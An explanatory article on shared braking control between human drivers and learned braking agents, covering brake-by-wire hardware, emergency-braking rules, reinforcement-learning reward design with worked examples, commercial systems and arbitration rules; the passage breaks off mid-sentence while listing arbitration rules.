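# Shared control of braking between a learned agent and a human driver

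## How drivers and machines brake a car

In shared control of braking, a human driver and a piece of software can both slow the same car. The driver uses the pedals. The software, called a braking agent, reads the car's sensors and chooses how hard to brake. A learned agent follows a rule produced by training, while a conventional agent follows one that engineers wrote by hand. The driver and the agent each have a demand, the deceleration or acceleration they request at a given moment, but the brakes can carry out only one instruction, the brake command. Authority is the power to decide that command. It has several parts, so one party may be able to start braking but not cancel it.

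In most new cars, the driver already shares braking with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to equip at least 95 percent of the cars, pickups and vans they sell in the US with AEB. They have now done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American car insurers. Production systems have mostly run on hand-written rules. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns its own rule by trial and error, is newer, and researchers have tried it for braking mainly in simulators.

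### From pedal to wheel

The international braking rule for passenger cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), divides braking equipment into the control, the transmission and the brake. The control is the part the driver acts on directly, normally the pedal. The brake is where the forces opposing the car's motion develop. The transmission is everything between them, and the regulation separates the part that governs the brakes from the part that supplies their energy. Software can intervene because the signal to brake and the braking force can come from different sources.

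In an older car, drivers largely do the braking themselves. The foot pushes the pedal, the pedal pushes a piston in the master cylinder, and fluid carries the pressure through pipes to the calipers, which squeeze pads against a disc at each wheel. According to *Drive-By-Wire Development Process Based on ROS for an Autonomous Electric Vehicle*, Malcolm Lougheed created the hydraulic brake in 1918, and Albert Dewandre added a servo in 1927 that uses engine vacuum to reduce the effort. Bosch's iBooster of 2013 uses an electric motor to amplify the driver's force.

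Brake-by-wire turns the pedal into a sensor. In *Next-Generation Pedal*, Gumiel, Mabe and colleagues (2023) describe how this works in the MK C1, which the supplier Continental announced in 2016. Before start-up, the valves between the master cylinder and the brake circuits are open. Once the unit has passed its self-tests, it closes them. The pedal then pushes fluid into a pedal feel simulator, which resists the foot. Sensors measure the pedal's travel and pressure, and an electric motor builds the pressure that reaches the wheels. If the controller has a fault or no power, the valves stay open and the foot works the brakes directly, but the pedal travels unusually far and feels spongy.

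Drivers had to rely on that hydraulic fallback when the electronics failed in an earlier by-wire system, and it gave them less stopping power than they expected. The failures led to the recall of over two million Mercedes cars. Newer designs drop the mechanical link. Bosch's system sends the driver's request over duplicate signal lines to two independent actuators, either of which can build pressure at all four wheels. Brembo has also removed the fluid, and Nedelea reports in *This New Tech Completely Changes How The Brake Pedal Works* that production for one large carmaker has begun.

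When the pedal only sends a request, software can change that request before it reaches the brakes. *Improved deep reinforcement learning controls anti-lock braking via electro-hydraulic composite systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an electric car in which a controller converts pedal displacement into a total braking force and divides it between the motors in the wheels and the hydraulic brakes. Anti-lock braking, which older cars with hydraulic brakes also have, releases pressure at a wheel that is about to lock, however hard the driver is pressing. Software can also add braking that the driver never requested. UNECE calls this automatically commanded braking, and its definition covers braking "with or without a direct action of the driver".

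### Types of assistance, and who watches the road

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Its braking is routine and mostly gentle. The driver steers, and is supposed to watch the road constantly and brake whenever the system does not slow the car enough.

AEB acts only when a crash is close. Under the UN rule for heavy vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the system "shall take no action in normal driving". The American rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, includes three functions in AEB. The car must warn the driver, brake by itself if the driver does not respond, and add force if the driver brakes too weakly. Here too the driver is supposed to be watching, and AEB is meant for moments when they are not. UN rules also require manufacturers to let the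 driver interrupt it.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. It expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year. The rule applies from September 2029, but IIHS notes that NHTSA now wants to delay it to 2031.

Brake assist adds to the driver's own braking. It can rely on the driver's use of the pedal alone. UNECE (2009) distinguished systems that recognise an emergency from the force on the pedal, from how fast the driver presses it, or from several criteria that include this speed. The version in the American rule adds force when the driver's braking is too weak to avoid a crash, which it can detect only with forward-looking sensors. In both versions, the driver has seen the danger and started to brake, and the software differs from the driver only in how hard it brakes.

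In driver-supervised automated driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, while the driver must keep watching and step in when the software makes a mistake. The driver is supposed to watch the road under all of these systems, but does all of the ordinary braking with AEB or brake assist, some of it with adaptive cruise control, and almost none under supervised automation.

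### Stopping distance and time to collision

A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) while braking. It also travels v times the reaction time before the brakes come on, and the stopping distance is the sum of these two distances.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) stops in 9.8 m if it decelerates at 9.8 m/s², about the most that good tyres manage on dry asphalt. At 5 m/s², a firm but not an emergency stop, it needs 19.3 m. One second of reaction time adds 13.9 m to either figure, for totals of 23.7 m and 33.2 m. At this speed, reacting a second late adds more stopping distance than braking half as hard as the tyres allow, which is the basic case for letting software start the braking.

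Some delay remains even when software controls the brakes. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the brakes with a first-order lag, in which the actual deceleration approaches the commanded value at a rate of (commanded − actual)/τ, where τ is a time constant of the hardware. This lag increases the stopping distance by slightly less than v × τ. If τ were 0.2 seconds, the car in the example would travel another 2.6 m. Grip also limits braking, since no brake command can produce 9.8 m/s² on ice or worn tyres.

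Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 13.9 m/s that is 27.8 m from a stationary van has a TTC of 2.0 seconds. The calculation assumes constant speed and direction, which makes TTC easy to compute and a natural basis for braking thresholds. Under a very simple rule in a software case study from *Automating Automotive Software Development* (2025), the car brakes fully when TTC is under 1.0 second, partially from 1.0 up to 2.0 seconds, and otherwise not at all.

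A TTC threshold that suits a town street is too late for a fast road, because the distance at which it triggers braking grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose partial braking is 4 m/s², the figure in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), and full braking is 9.8 m/s² with no lag. At 50 km/h, partial braking begins 27.8 m from the van and stops the car in 24.1 m, so full braking is not needed. At 100 km/h, partial braking begins at 55.6 m. Full braking follows about 1.3 seconds later, with 22.5 m left, and the car still hits the van at roughly 29 km/h.

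*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) lists production algorithms for automatic emergency braking (AEB) that wait until the last moment at which braking is still feasible, check whether the driver could still escape by steering or accelerating, or delay full braking for comfort. Waiting helps because the earlier a system brakes, the more often it will brake for a danger that the driver was about to deal with, or for no danger at all. Automatic braking without real danger is called false activation, or popularly phantom braking.

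### Learning to brake by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns when to brake through practice instead of following a hand-written threshold. At each moment it receives a state, which describes the situation and may include the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. It then picks an action, such as a brake pressure. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After the action, the car moves into a new state and the training program returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. An untrained policy is little better than random, so the simulated car crashes often at first. The learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

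The agent maximises its total reward over time, not just the next reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a crash ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as a crash now. If γ is too low, the agent brakes late.

Researchers have trained deep neural networks to brake in this way since 2017. A recent example comes from Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, who used the driving simulator CARLA and a crossing where something may hide the pedestrian from view. The state is a greyscale picture from a dashboard camera, 224 pixels square. The action is one number between −1 and 1 that sets throttle and brake. The safety part of the reward is

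−(ζ · v²/(d + ε) + η · [1 if d = 0, otherwise 0])

where v is the car's speed, d the distance to the pedestrian, ζ and η positive weights, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term is the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The first is stopping distance in another form: v²/(2d) is the deceleration that would just stop the car in the distance left. At 50 km/h that is 3.5 m/s² with the pedestrian 27.8 m away and 9.6 m/s² at 10 m, so the penalty climbs as the car runs out of room. A separate term rewards speed. Without it, the safest policy would be never to drive off.

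Such an agent cannot be trained on public roads because it learns from its crashes. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), training takes millions of interactions, so it relies on simulators. This leads to the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of performance when real roads and brakes differ from simulated ones. One remedy is to vary the simulation. Liu and colleagues trained an anti-lock controller under random road grip and random actuator conditions, and included recent past states in its input so that it could allow for slow hydraulics. Tests with real-time hardware in the loop agreed closely with their simulations. A few policies have been tested on full-size cars. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a production-level car using a learned policy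 avoided an obstacle on a slippery road from about 15 m/s, with a larger safety margin than a conventional planner achieved. The test compared two automatic controllers, so it does not show how the policy would work with a driver who was also using the pedals.

### Why designers might want a learned rule, and what they give up

In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), engineers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto call braking rules with fixed time-to-collision or distance thresholds brittle under sensor noise, tracking errors and rare kinds of encounter. Their network takes in 60 frames of movement by the car and the road users around it, and outputs the probability that the car should brake. Li Auto put the network into hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Over more than a billion kilometres, correct activations outnumbered false ones by more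 than 100 to 1, and accident-free mileage was 35 percent higher than with the company's rule-only system.

This is the best road evidence for learned braking so far, but it comes from semi-supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had one network label driving data for another, with a small set of human-labelled cases to keep those labels accurate. The human labels were inconsistent because annotators with different tolerances for risk disagreed about when the car should brake. Reinforcement learning does not need such labels, and it can learn a whole sequence of braking, easing off and braking again, whereas Li Auto's network decides only whether to trigger braking. A trained policy also runs quickly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used tenth-scale cars, the policy computed its output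 64 times faster than a controller that plans ahead by optimisation.

The designer still has to write the reward by hand and usually tunes it by trial and error, as *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) points out. Safety, progress and comfort conflict, and the weights given to them determine how early the car brakes only indirectly, through training. With the TTC rule above, anyone can work out in advance that the car will brake fully at 0.9 seconds, and an engineer can change that by editing one number. Finding out when a neural network will brake requires running it on the case in question, and even if it brakes well there, it may not in a slightly different case.

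Testing gives limited assurance that a learned agent will behave safely. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), simulations tend to leave out actuation errors and so overstate safety margins, and finite training covers only a fraction of the rare situations in which an agent may behave unsafely. Li Auto's engineers found that self-reinforcing errors in training caused "seemingly inexplicable false activations" in ordinary driving. As part of the fix, they added a hand-written check, based on the physics of motion, to restrict which machine-generated labels the network could learn from. Other designers keep hand-written triggers alongside the learned component or place a separate safety filter after it.

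## A learned braking policy and what it leaves out

*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an early braking agent that is simple enough to check by hand. Chae, Kang and colleagues trained it in a simulator for a single situation, in which a car drives straight along an urban road and a pedestrian at the roadside may step out. Researchers have since built more capable agents, but this paper gives the complete reward formula, including the constants, so readers can work out when the agent gains by braking and when a driver would disagree with it.

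### What the agent observes and controls

The agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, along the road and across it. Its input covers the last five time steps, 15 numbers in all, so it also shows how the pedestrian is moving. Every 0.1 seconds the agent chooses a deceleration of 0, 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². At 0 the car keeps its current speed. The agent cannot make the car accelerate.

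Each practice run, or episode, begins with the car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian five seconds ahead. In half the episodes the pedestrian stays at the roadside, and in the other half they cross at 2 to 4 m/s, setting off when the car is 1.5 to 4 seconds away. If the car comes within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian, this counts as a collision and the episode ends. An episode also ends if the car stops or passes the pedestrian, or if the pedestrian reaches the other side.

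### How it learns the value of braking

The learning method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the braking level with the highest value. After each step the algorithm corrects its estimate:

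Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + k · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, γ is the discount factor and k is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate for not braking is −4, the reward for the step is 0, and the best action in the next state has a value of −10. With γ = 0.9, the updated target is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from −4 to −4.5. Over many episodes, these updates spread the penalty for a collision back to the earlier moments when braking would have prevented it.

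Speed and position vary continuously, so no table could hold a value for every state. Chae and colleagues instead used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the 15 numbers and outputs four values, one for each braking level. Training adjusts the network to reduce the square of the term in brackets. A second copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only occasionally, provides the value of the next state, which keeps the target steady.

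The algorithm also stores the last 10,000 steps and draws 32 of them at random for each update. Each collision occupies a single step at the end of an episode, so few of the draws included any, and training never settled. Chae and colleagues added a "trauma memory", which holds 1,000 collision steps and contributes 10 to every update. Collisions then made up nearly a quarter of the training examples, and the total reward levelled off at a high value after about 2,000 episodes. The added collisions probably also make the agent somewhat more cautious than the reward alone would, because when an action only sometimes leads to a crash, the network trains on the crash too often and overestimates the risk.

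### What the reward favours

The reward at each step is

r = −(α · d² + β) · Δv − (η · v² + λ) · [1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0]

where d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δv is the speed lost in that step and v is the car's speed. The constants are α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100. The first part penalises braking, and more heavily the further away the pedestrian is. Its purpose is to stop the agent from braking too early.

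One step of medium braking, at 5.9 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, takes 0.59 m/s off the speed. At 40 m from the pedestrian it costs (0.001 × 1,600 + 0.1) × 0.59, or about 1.0. At 10 m it costs 0.12. The same calculation for a whole stop from 50 km/h, ending 5 m from the pedestrian, gives these totals before discounting:

| Deceleration | Braking starts at | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m/s² | 38 m | 6.3 |
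| 5.9 m/s² | 21 m | 3.2 |
| 9.8 m/s² | 15 m | 2.5 |

The gentle stop receives the largest penalty and the emergency stop the smallest. Since the penalty for a collision is about 100, the reduction of 3.9 from braking late and hard would justify an extra collision risk of nearly 4 percentage points. Few drivers would accept that risk to avoid slowing down early. The designer never chose this trade-off directly, and it is apparent only after multiplying out the constants.

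Impact speed hardly affects the collision penalty, which is 100.1 at 10 km/h and 102.8 at 60 km/h. Chae and colleagues included the speed term because they expected that the agent would otherwise not slow down before an unavoidable crash. With their constants, the term is often too small to have that effect. Slowing by 1 m/s at 20 m from the pedestrian adds a braking penalty of 0.5 but reduces the collision penalty by only about 0.02 × v (with v in m/s), which is 0.33 at 60 km/h. At 10 m, the same braking lowers the total penalty only above 36 km/h. In the tests, the agent still braked fully before unavoidable collisions, perhaps because the network did not distinguish them sharply from avoidable ones.

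A different reward can make the agent start braking earlier. Asodia and colleagues penalised driving towards a pedestrian from the start, whereas the 2017 formula gives no penalty for this until the collision itself. They also summed separate components for safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, and used a symbolic reasoning module to set the weights.

### Results in the simulator

Chae and colleagues tested the trained agent with pedestrians who always crossed. They ran 10,000 trials for each of 16 values of time to collision (TTC), measured when the pedestrian set off.

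| TTC when the pedestrian sets off | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 61.29% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% |
| 1.5 s to 3.9 s (13 values) | 0% |

They attribute the collisions below 1.5 seconds to cars that were going too fast to stop even under full braking. Arithmetic supports this for the fastest cars. At 60 km/h and a TTC of 0.9 seconds, the pedestrian is 15 m away, which leaves 12 m before the 3 m safety line, but a full stop takes 14.2 m. For each TTC value with no collisions in 10,000 trials, the true collision rate is below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

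That confidence applies only to the simulation. The pedestrians either stood still or walked straight across, and the agent received their position directly, with slight noise, so it never had to recognise a person in a camera image. The agent also passed simulated versions of the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, without a collision at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. In those tests the pedestrian set off when the car was 4 seconds away, at the easy end of the range.

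### The same agent with a driver at the pedals

Only the agent can change the car's speed in the simulation. Its demand becomes the brake command unaltered, and no one can add to the braking or cancel it. This is because the simulation has no driver. Chae and colleagues were designing for fully autonomous vehicles, so they had no reason to include one.

If this agent shared a car with a human driver, it would often start braking after the driver did. A driver who prefers the gentle stop in the table above starts braking at 38 m, about 1.7 seconds before the agent would need to begin the stop with the lowest penalty. Many drivers also ease off for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but the agent drove past without stopping in every test with a stationary pedestrian.

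The agent's input contains no pedal signal, so it would detect the driver's braking only as a fall in speed, which a slope could also cause. While the driver is braking, the agent's choice of 0 m/s² is ambiguous. If it means "add no braking", the driver slows the car as intended. If it means "keep the current speed", as it did in the simulation, carrying it out would cancel the driver's braking. The agent also could not recognise a driver who accelerates to get clear of a hazard. Some later agents take the driver into account, for example by monitoring drowsiness.

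The agent handles sudden hazards better than a driver because it reacts within a fraction of a second. At 60 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of one second needs about 34 m to stop outside the safety line, so the car must be at least 2.0 seconds away when a pedestrian sets off. The agent avoided every collision at 1.5 seconds. However, a driver who sees a situation developing can act before the agent gains anything from braking. Sharing the brakes makes sense only if it preserves both the agent's fast reactions and the driver's anticipation.

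### Adding the accelerator

Four fixed braking levels make driving jerky. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad, 2020) describes another group's earlier brake-only agent, which was trained with continuous actions and exceeded comfortable deceleration less often than agents based on deep Q-networks or fuzzy rules. Dubey and colleagues used the same learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient, in which one network proposes an action and a second estimates its value. Their agent outputs a number between −1 and 1, with negative values applying the brake and positive values the throttle.

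The agent trained for 2,000 episodes in the CARLA simulator on two situations. In the first, an obstacle stands 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 to 100 km/h. In the second, two cars approach a crossing from 45 m away and the other driver ignores the traffic rules. The agent observes relative position and relative velocity over the last ten steps.

For the stationary obstacle, the reward is +0.5 for each step without trouble. The penalty is at least 50 + 0.01v² for a collision and 15 + 0.01d² for stopping too far from the obstacle. Stopping 50 m short therefore carries a penalty of 40, nearly as large as the penalty of about 51 for hitting the obstacle at 30 km/h. A human driver might find an early stop annoying, but would hardly consider it almost as bad as a moderate crash.

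The published results are learning curves and one example run, in which the car brakes to a standstill for the crossing vehicle and then drives on. They don't include a collision rate to compare with the 2017 tests. Dubey and colleagues attribute occasional drops in reward to runs that start at 100 km/h, where they consider a collision unavoidable. But the car has 55 m to stop before it reaches the 5 m safety distance, so a collision is unavoidable only if the simulated car brakes at less than about 7 m/s². Some of the drops may therefore be due to mistakes by the agent.

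Giving the agent throttle control creates a new kind of conflict with the driver. A brake-only agent can brake when the driver does not want to, or fail to brake when the driver wants to. An agent that also has the throttle can apply it while the driver is pressing the brake, and it may set off again after an emergency stop before the driver is ready.

### Braking for three vehicles at once

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, trained an agent to reduce harm to everyone in a line of three vehicles. The first vehicle brakes as hard as it can for an obstacle, and the third does the same after a delay. The agent can brake or accelerate only the middle vehicle, and it receives the others' positions, speeds and braking limits by radio.

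The harms to the two vehicles in a collision add up to the square of the closing speed, with the lighter vehicle bearing the larger share. A collision at 10 m/s therefore counts four times as much as one at 5 m/s. This gives impact speed the importance it lacked in the 2017 reward. Three further terms penalise short gaps and low TTC, penalise abrupt changes in braking, and add a bonus if there is no collision.

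Wang and colleagues check the learned policy against an older formula, which calculates the constant deceleration that would cause the least harm. The software simulates what the learned policy would do and uses that policy only if its predicted harm is no higher than the formula's. To test this safeguard, they deliberately used a policy that had not finished training and ran 5,000 simulated emergencies. On its own, the policy collided less often than the formula (74.7 against 85.3 percent) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). Choosing between them case by case reduced collisions to 59.9 percent and average harm to 7.4.

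A second test used fully trained policies in 10,000 emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. PPO and SAC are learning algorithms.

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Collision rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned with safeguard (SAC) | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned with safeguard (PPO) | 59.7% | 5.6 |

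Full braking does so badly partly because, in this set-up, the middle vehicle can brake sooner and harder than the one behind it. It can brake at 7 m/s² after 0.5 seconds, compared with 6 m/s² after 0.8 seconds for the vehicle behind, so a hard stop risks a collision from behind. The safeguard also depends on accurate predictions. If a person were driving the last vehicle and braked later than the message indicated, the calculated harm would be wrong for both strategies.

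Sharing control with this agent would be hard because its best action can look like a malfunction. In one example, the PPO policy accelerated before it braked fully. This made sense because the vehicle ahead had been going faster and the one behind was closing in, but a driver would see brake lights 5 m ahead and feel the car speed up. Most drivers would stamp on the brake, the strategy with the worst results in the table. The reward also gives harm to the other vehicles the same weight as harm to the driver's own, which the driver may not accept.

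### Cars on sale in 2026

Some cars on sale in 2026 brake with a policy trained partly by reinforcement learning, according to their makers. The documented cases are driver-supervised automated driving systems. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which appear in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training. Tesla credits training on hard examples from its fleet with better behaviour at traffic lights, including stopping at yellow ones, and says it added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals. In *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, Tesla describes the network as imitating good human driving, so reinforcement learning is one part of the training, on top of imitation.

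The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) similarly announced in April that its R7 model, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated world, had entered mass production. It had earlier said that the Buick Electra L7 would use the previous model, R6, also trained by reinforcement learning. More than 800,000 vehicles use some Momenta system, but that figure covers all of its products. These announcements do not include a reward formula, so outsiders cannot repeat for these cars the calculation that the 2017 paper allows.

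*World Engine* (2026) describes such training in more detail. It first trains a driving model to imitate more than 80,000 hours of real driving, then identifies situations in which the model fails. It rebuilds these as realistic simulations, varies the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and trains the model further with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. Concentrating on failures serves the same purpose as the trauma memory of 2017. A penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the imitated one should also keep its braking closer to what drivers expect.

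This extra training cut collisions by up to 45.5 percent across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios when applied to the development version of a mass-produced driver-assistance system. The driver never had to take over during a 200 km road test, but that distance is far too short to measure a crash rate.

Tesla has much more road data, but the data do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The company reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. The FSD figures also include the supervising driver's interventions, so they describe the driver and the software together. Version 15 reached early-access users in November 2026. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive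 Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions but does not give the baseline.

No carmaker appears to have documented an automatic emergency braking (AEB) policy trained by reinforcement learning. Li Auto's learned system comes closest, but its training was semi-supervised. Tesla counts AEB activations separately from FSD's ordinary driving, and its description of the neural network refers only to FSD.

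Tesla has nevertheless begun to use FSD as an emergency system while a person is driving. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that a feature introduced in September 2026 can activate FSD when a collision is imminent and AEB may not be enough. According to Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*, FSD can then steer, brake and accelerate, but only on divided highways, below 85 mph (137 km/h) and with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

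FSD can also take over from an inattentive driver. In an early description, Tesla said this could happen if the driver was inattentive or seemed to have switched FSD off by accident. The later wording, in Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*, joins the two conditions with "and". When Electrek reported on the feature, Tesla had not said whether drivers could turn it off, or how the software decides that steering is safer than braking.

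## Authority over the brakes and the rules that combine two demands

Whether a driver can turn off an emergency feature such as Tesla's is a separate question from whether the driver can cancel it once it has started to brake. A car could allow either one without the other. Authority over the brakes consists of four powers:

- to start braking when the other party is not asking for any
- to add to the braking that the other party asks for
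- to cancel or reduce the braking that the other party asks for
- to switch the agent off beforehand, which is called deactivation.

In conventional automatic emergency braking (AEB), the agent can start braking and add to it. The driver can do the same and, under UN rules, can also cancel the agent's braking. Anti-lock braking can cancel braking only in a limited way, by releasing pressure that the driver is asking for.

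### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Carmakers and regulators set authority in advance. Control is what a party is doing to the car at a given moment. While AEB is stopping the car, the agent is in control, although the driver may still have the authority to cancel. Ability is the capacity to do the job. A driver looking at a phone has the authority to brake but, for a second or two, can't. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues) connects these terms to accountability and to whether people have meaningful control over a machine.

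It would be unfair to hold drivers responsible for braking they had no authority to change, and unwise to give an agent more authority than its ability justifies. Drivers ought not to have more authority than their ability justifies either, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) is an exception. It acts because the driver seems unable to react in time, yet the driver can still cancel it. This protects against the agent's mistakes, but it also allows a driver who misreads an emergency to cancel braking that would have worked.

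The best-known scale of automation, devised by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, does not separate these powers. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a ten-level version. At level 6 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. AEB does not wait for a veto, which puts it at level 7 or above, but the driver can still cancel the braking once it has started. No level describes that combination, or a driver and a computer that both brake and differ only in how hard.

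### Acting together or taking turns

Sheridan and Verplank called control shared when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and traded when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, count AEB as traded control because it activates by itself in an emergency and overrides the driver. That fits while the driver's foot is off the brake, but once the driver presses the pedal too, control is shared because both are braking at the same time.

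Researchers do not use the two terms consistently. Wang, Na and colleagues reverse the definitions in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*. Inagaki uses "sharing" broadly to cover a machine that extends a person's strength, as a brake servo does, one that relieves a person of some of the effort, and one that takes over a separate part of the task, such as speed while the driver steers. According to Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, most researchers do not count a split between speed and steering as sharing. In 2018, Abbink and others proposed a stricter definition, which requires both parties to act continuously on the same task and each to be capable of doing it alone. It excludes warnings, because the driver then does all the braking, and anti-lock braking, because no driver could do that job.

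The driver and the agent can also disagree over braking because they disagree about the manoeuvre or the goal. *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* treats sharing as cooperation at the level of control, while cooperation in general extends to manoeuvres and goals. If the driver is closing on a lorry to overtake it and the agent expects to stay behind, their demands will conflict even if both have judged the distance correctly.

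Trading control requires someone to decide when control of the brakes passes between the driver and the agent. If only the driver may decide, the agent cannot help a driver who has not noticed the danger. If the agent may decide, the driver loses final authority, at least for a moment.

De Winter and Abbink disagree about which arrangement suits cars. Abbink favours a form of sharing in which the automation pushes on the steering wheel or pedal and the driver can feel it and push back, so that the driver stays involved and ready to catch the automation's errors. De Winter replies that the driver's own errors can then still affect the car. He uses a simulator study of emergency steering to calculate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acted correctly in 99 percent of them. Trading would lead to 10 collisions, sharing with strong guidance to 55, and sharing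 with weak guidance to 228.

Those figures are good evidence for trading in real emergencies, but they leave out interventions when there is no emergency. On a test track, Petermeijer and others guided a car closely past a parked one. With trading, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers preferred sharing, which let them correct the automation without switching it off, although they felt the wheel resist. Petermeijer concludes that trading suits simple environments and sharing suits moderately complex ones. He considers AEB a simple case because it is fairly easy to tell that a crash is imminent and that hard braking is the best response. That holds for most rear-end crashes, but false activations show that it isn't always easy to tell whether a crash is imminent.

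Whether the driver or the automation has final authority also depends on the hardware. Marcano and colleagues distinguish systems in which the driver's control is mechanically connected to the wheels from by-wire systems. With a mechanical connection, a driver who applies enough force prevails. In a by-wire system, the automation can have final authority. As more cars get brake-by-wire, the arbitration rule, which turns the two demands into one brake command, matters more than how hard the driver can press the pedal. Most of the systems that Marcano and colleagues review share the steering wheel, and only a few use the pedals, so much of the evidence on arbitration comes from steering.

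### Five arbitration rules

In the formulas below, D is the driver's demand, A is the agent's demand and B is the brake command. All three are decelerations in m/s². D is negative when the driver is accelerating. If B is negative, the brakes stay off and the car speeds up.

One simple rule is that the larger demand wins:

B = max(D, A)

Either party can start or increase braking, but neither can cancel the other's braking. The drawback is that pressing the pedal sometimes has no effect. If the agent is braking at 6 m/s², the driver can increase the pedal demand from 0 to 6 m/s² without feeling any change in deceleration.

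Adding the demands solves that problem:

B = D + A

Every movement of the brake pedal now has an effect. The accelerator works too, since it counts as a negative demand and reduces the total. However, if the driver and the agent both see the same danger and each demands the 5 m/s² of braking needed to avoid it, the car brakes at 10 m/s², or as close to that as the tyres allow.

A patent application from Toyota and the brake supplier ADVICS, *Control Device for Vehicle, Actuator System, Control Method, Non-Transitory Storage Medium* (Miyake and Yasui, 2022), combines features of both rules. When a driver presses the brake while the car is already braking automatically, the controller stores the automatic demand at that moment and adds part of it to the driver's demand. The added part then shrinks, at a fixed rate while the driver holds the pedal steady and at a rate that depends on the pedal's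 movement while the driver presses further or eases off. If the car is braking automatically at 4 m/s², the driver demands 3 m/s² and the added part has shrunk to 2 m/s², the brake command is 5 m/s². The larger-demand rule would have left it at 4 m/s². The application requires that pressing the pedal either increase or maintain the braking, so the driver never feels it weaken in response.

Both kinds of addition change how hard the car brakes for a given press of the pedal. According to *Bolstering Driver Braking Confidence*, an average driver brakes more than 290 times a day and comes to expect a particular response. A driver who presses for a gentle stop but gets a hard one because the agent was already braking may ease off when the extra braking is useful.

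The weighted average gives each party a fraction of the command:

B = λA + (1 − λ)D

Here λ is the agent's weight, between 0 and 1, so the agent decides alone when λ = 1. Marcano and colleagues use this convention in their review, but Wang, Na and colleagues attach λ to the driver's input in theirs, so λ = 1 means that the driver decides alone. The weight can be fixed, or it can vary with the driver's state, the time to collision (TTC) or other measurements.

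A switch gives the whole command to one party at a time:

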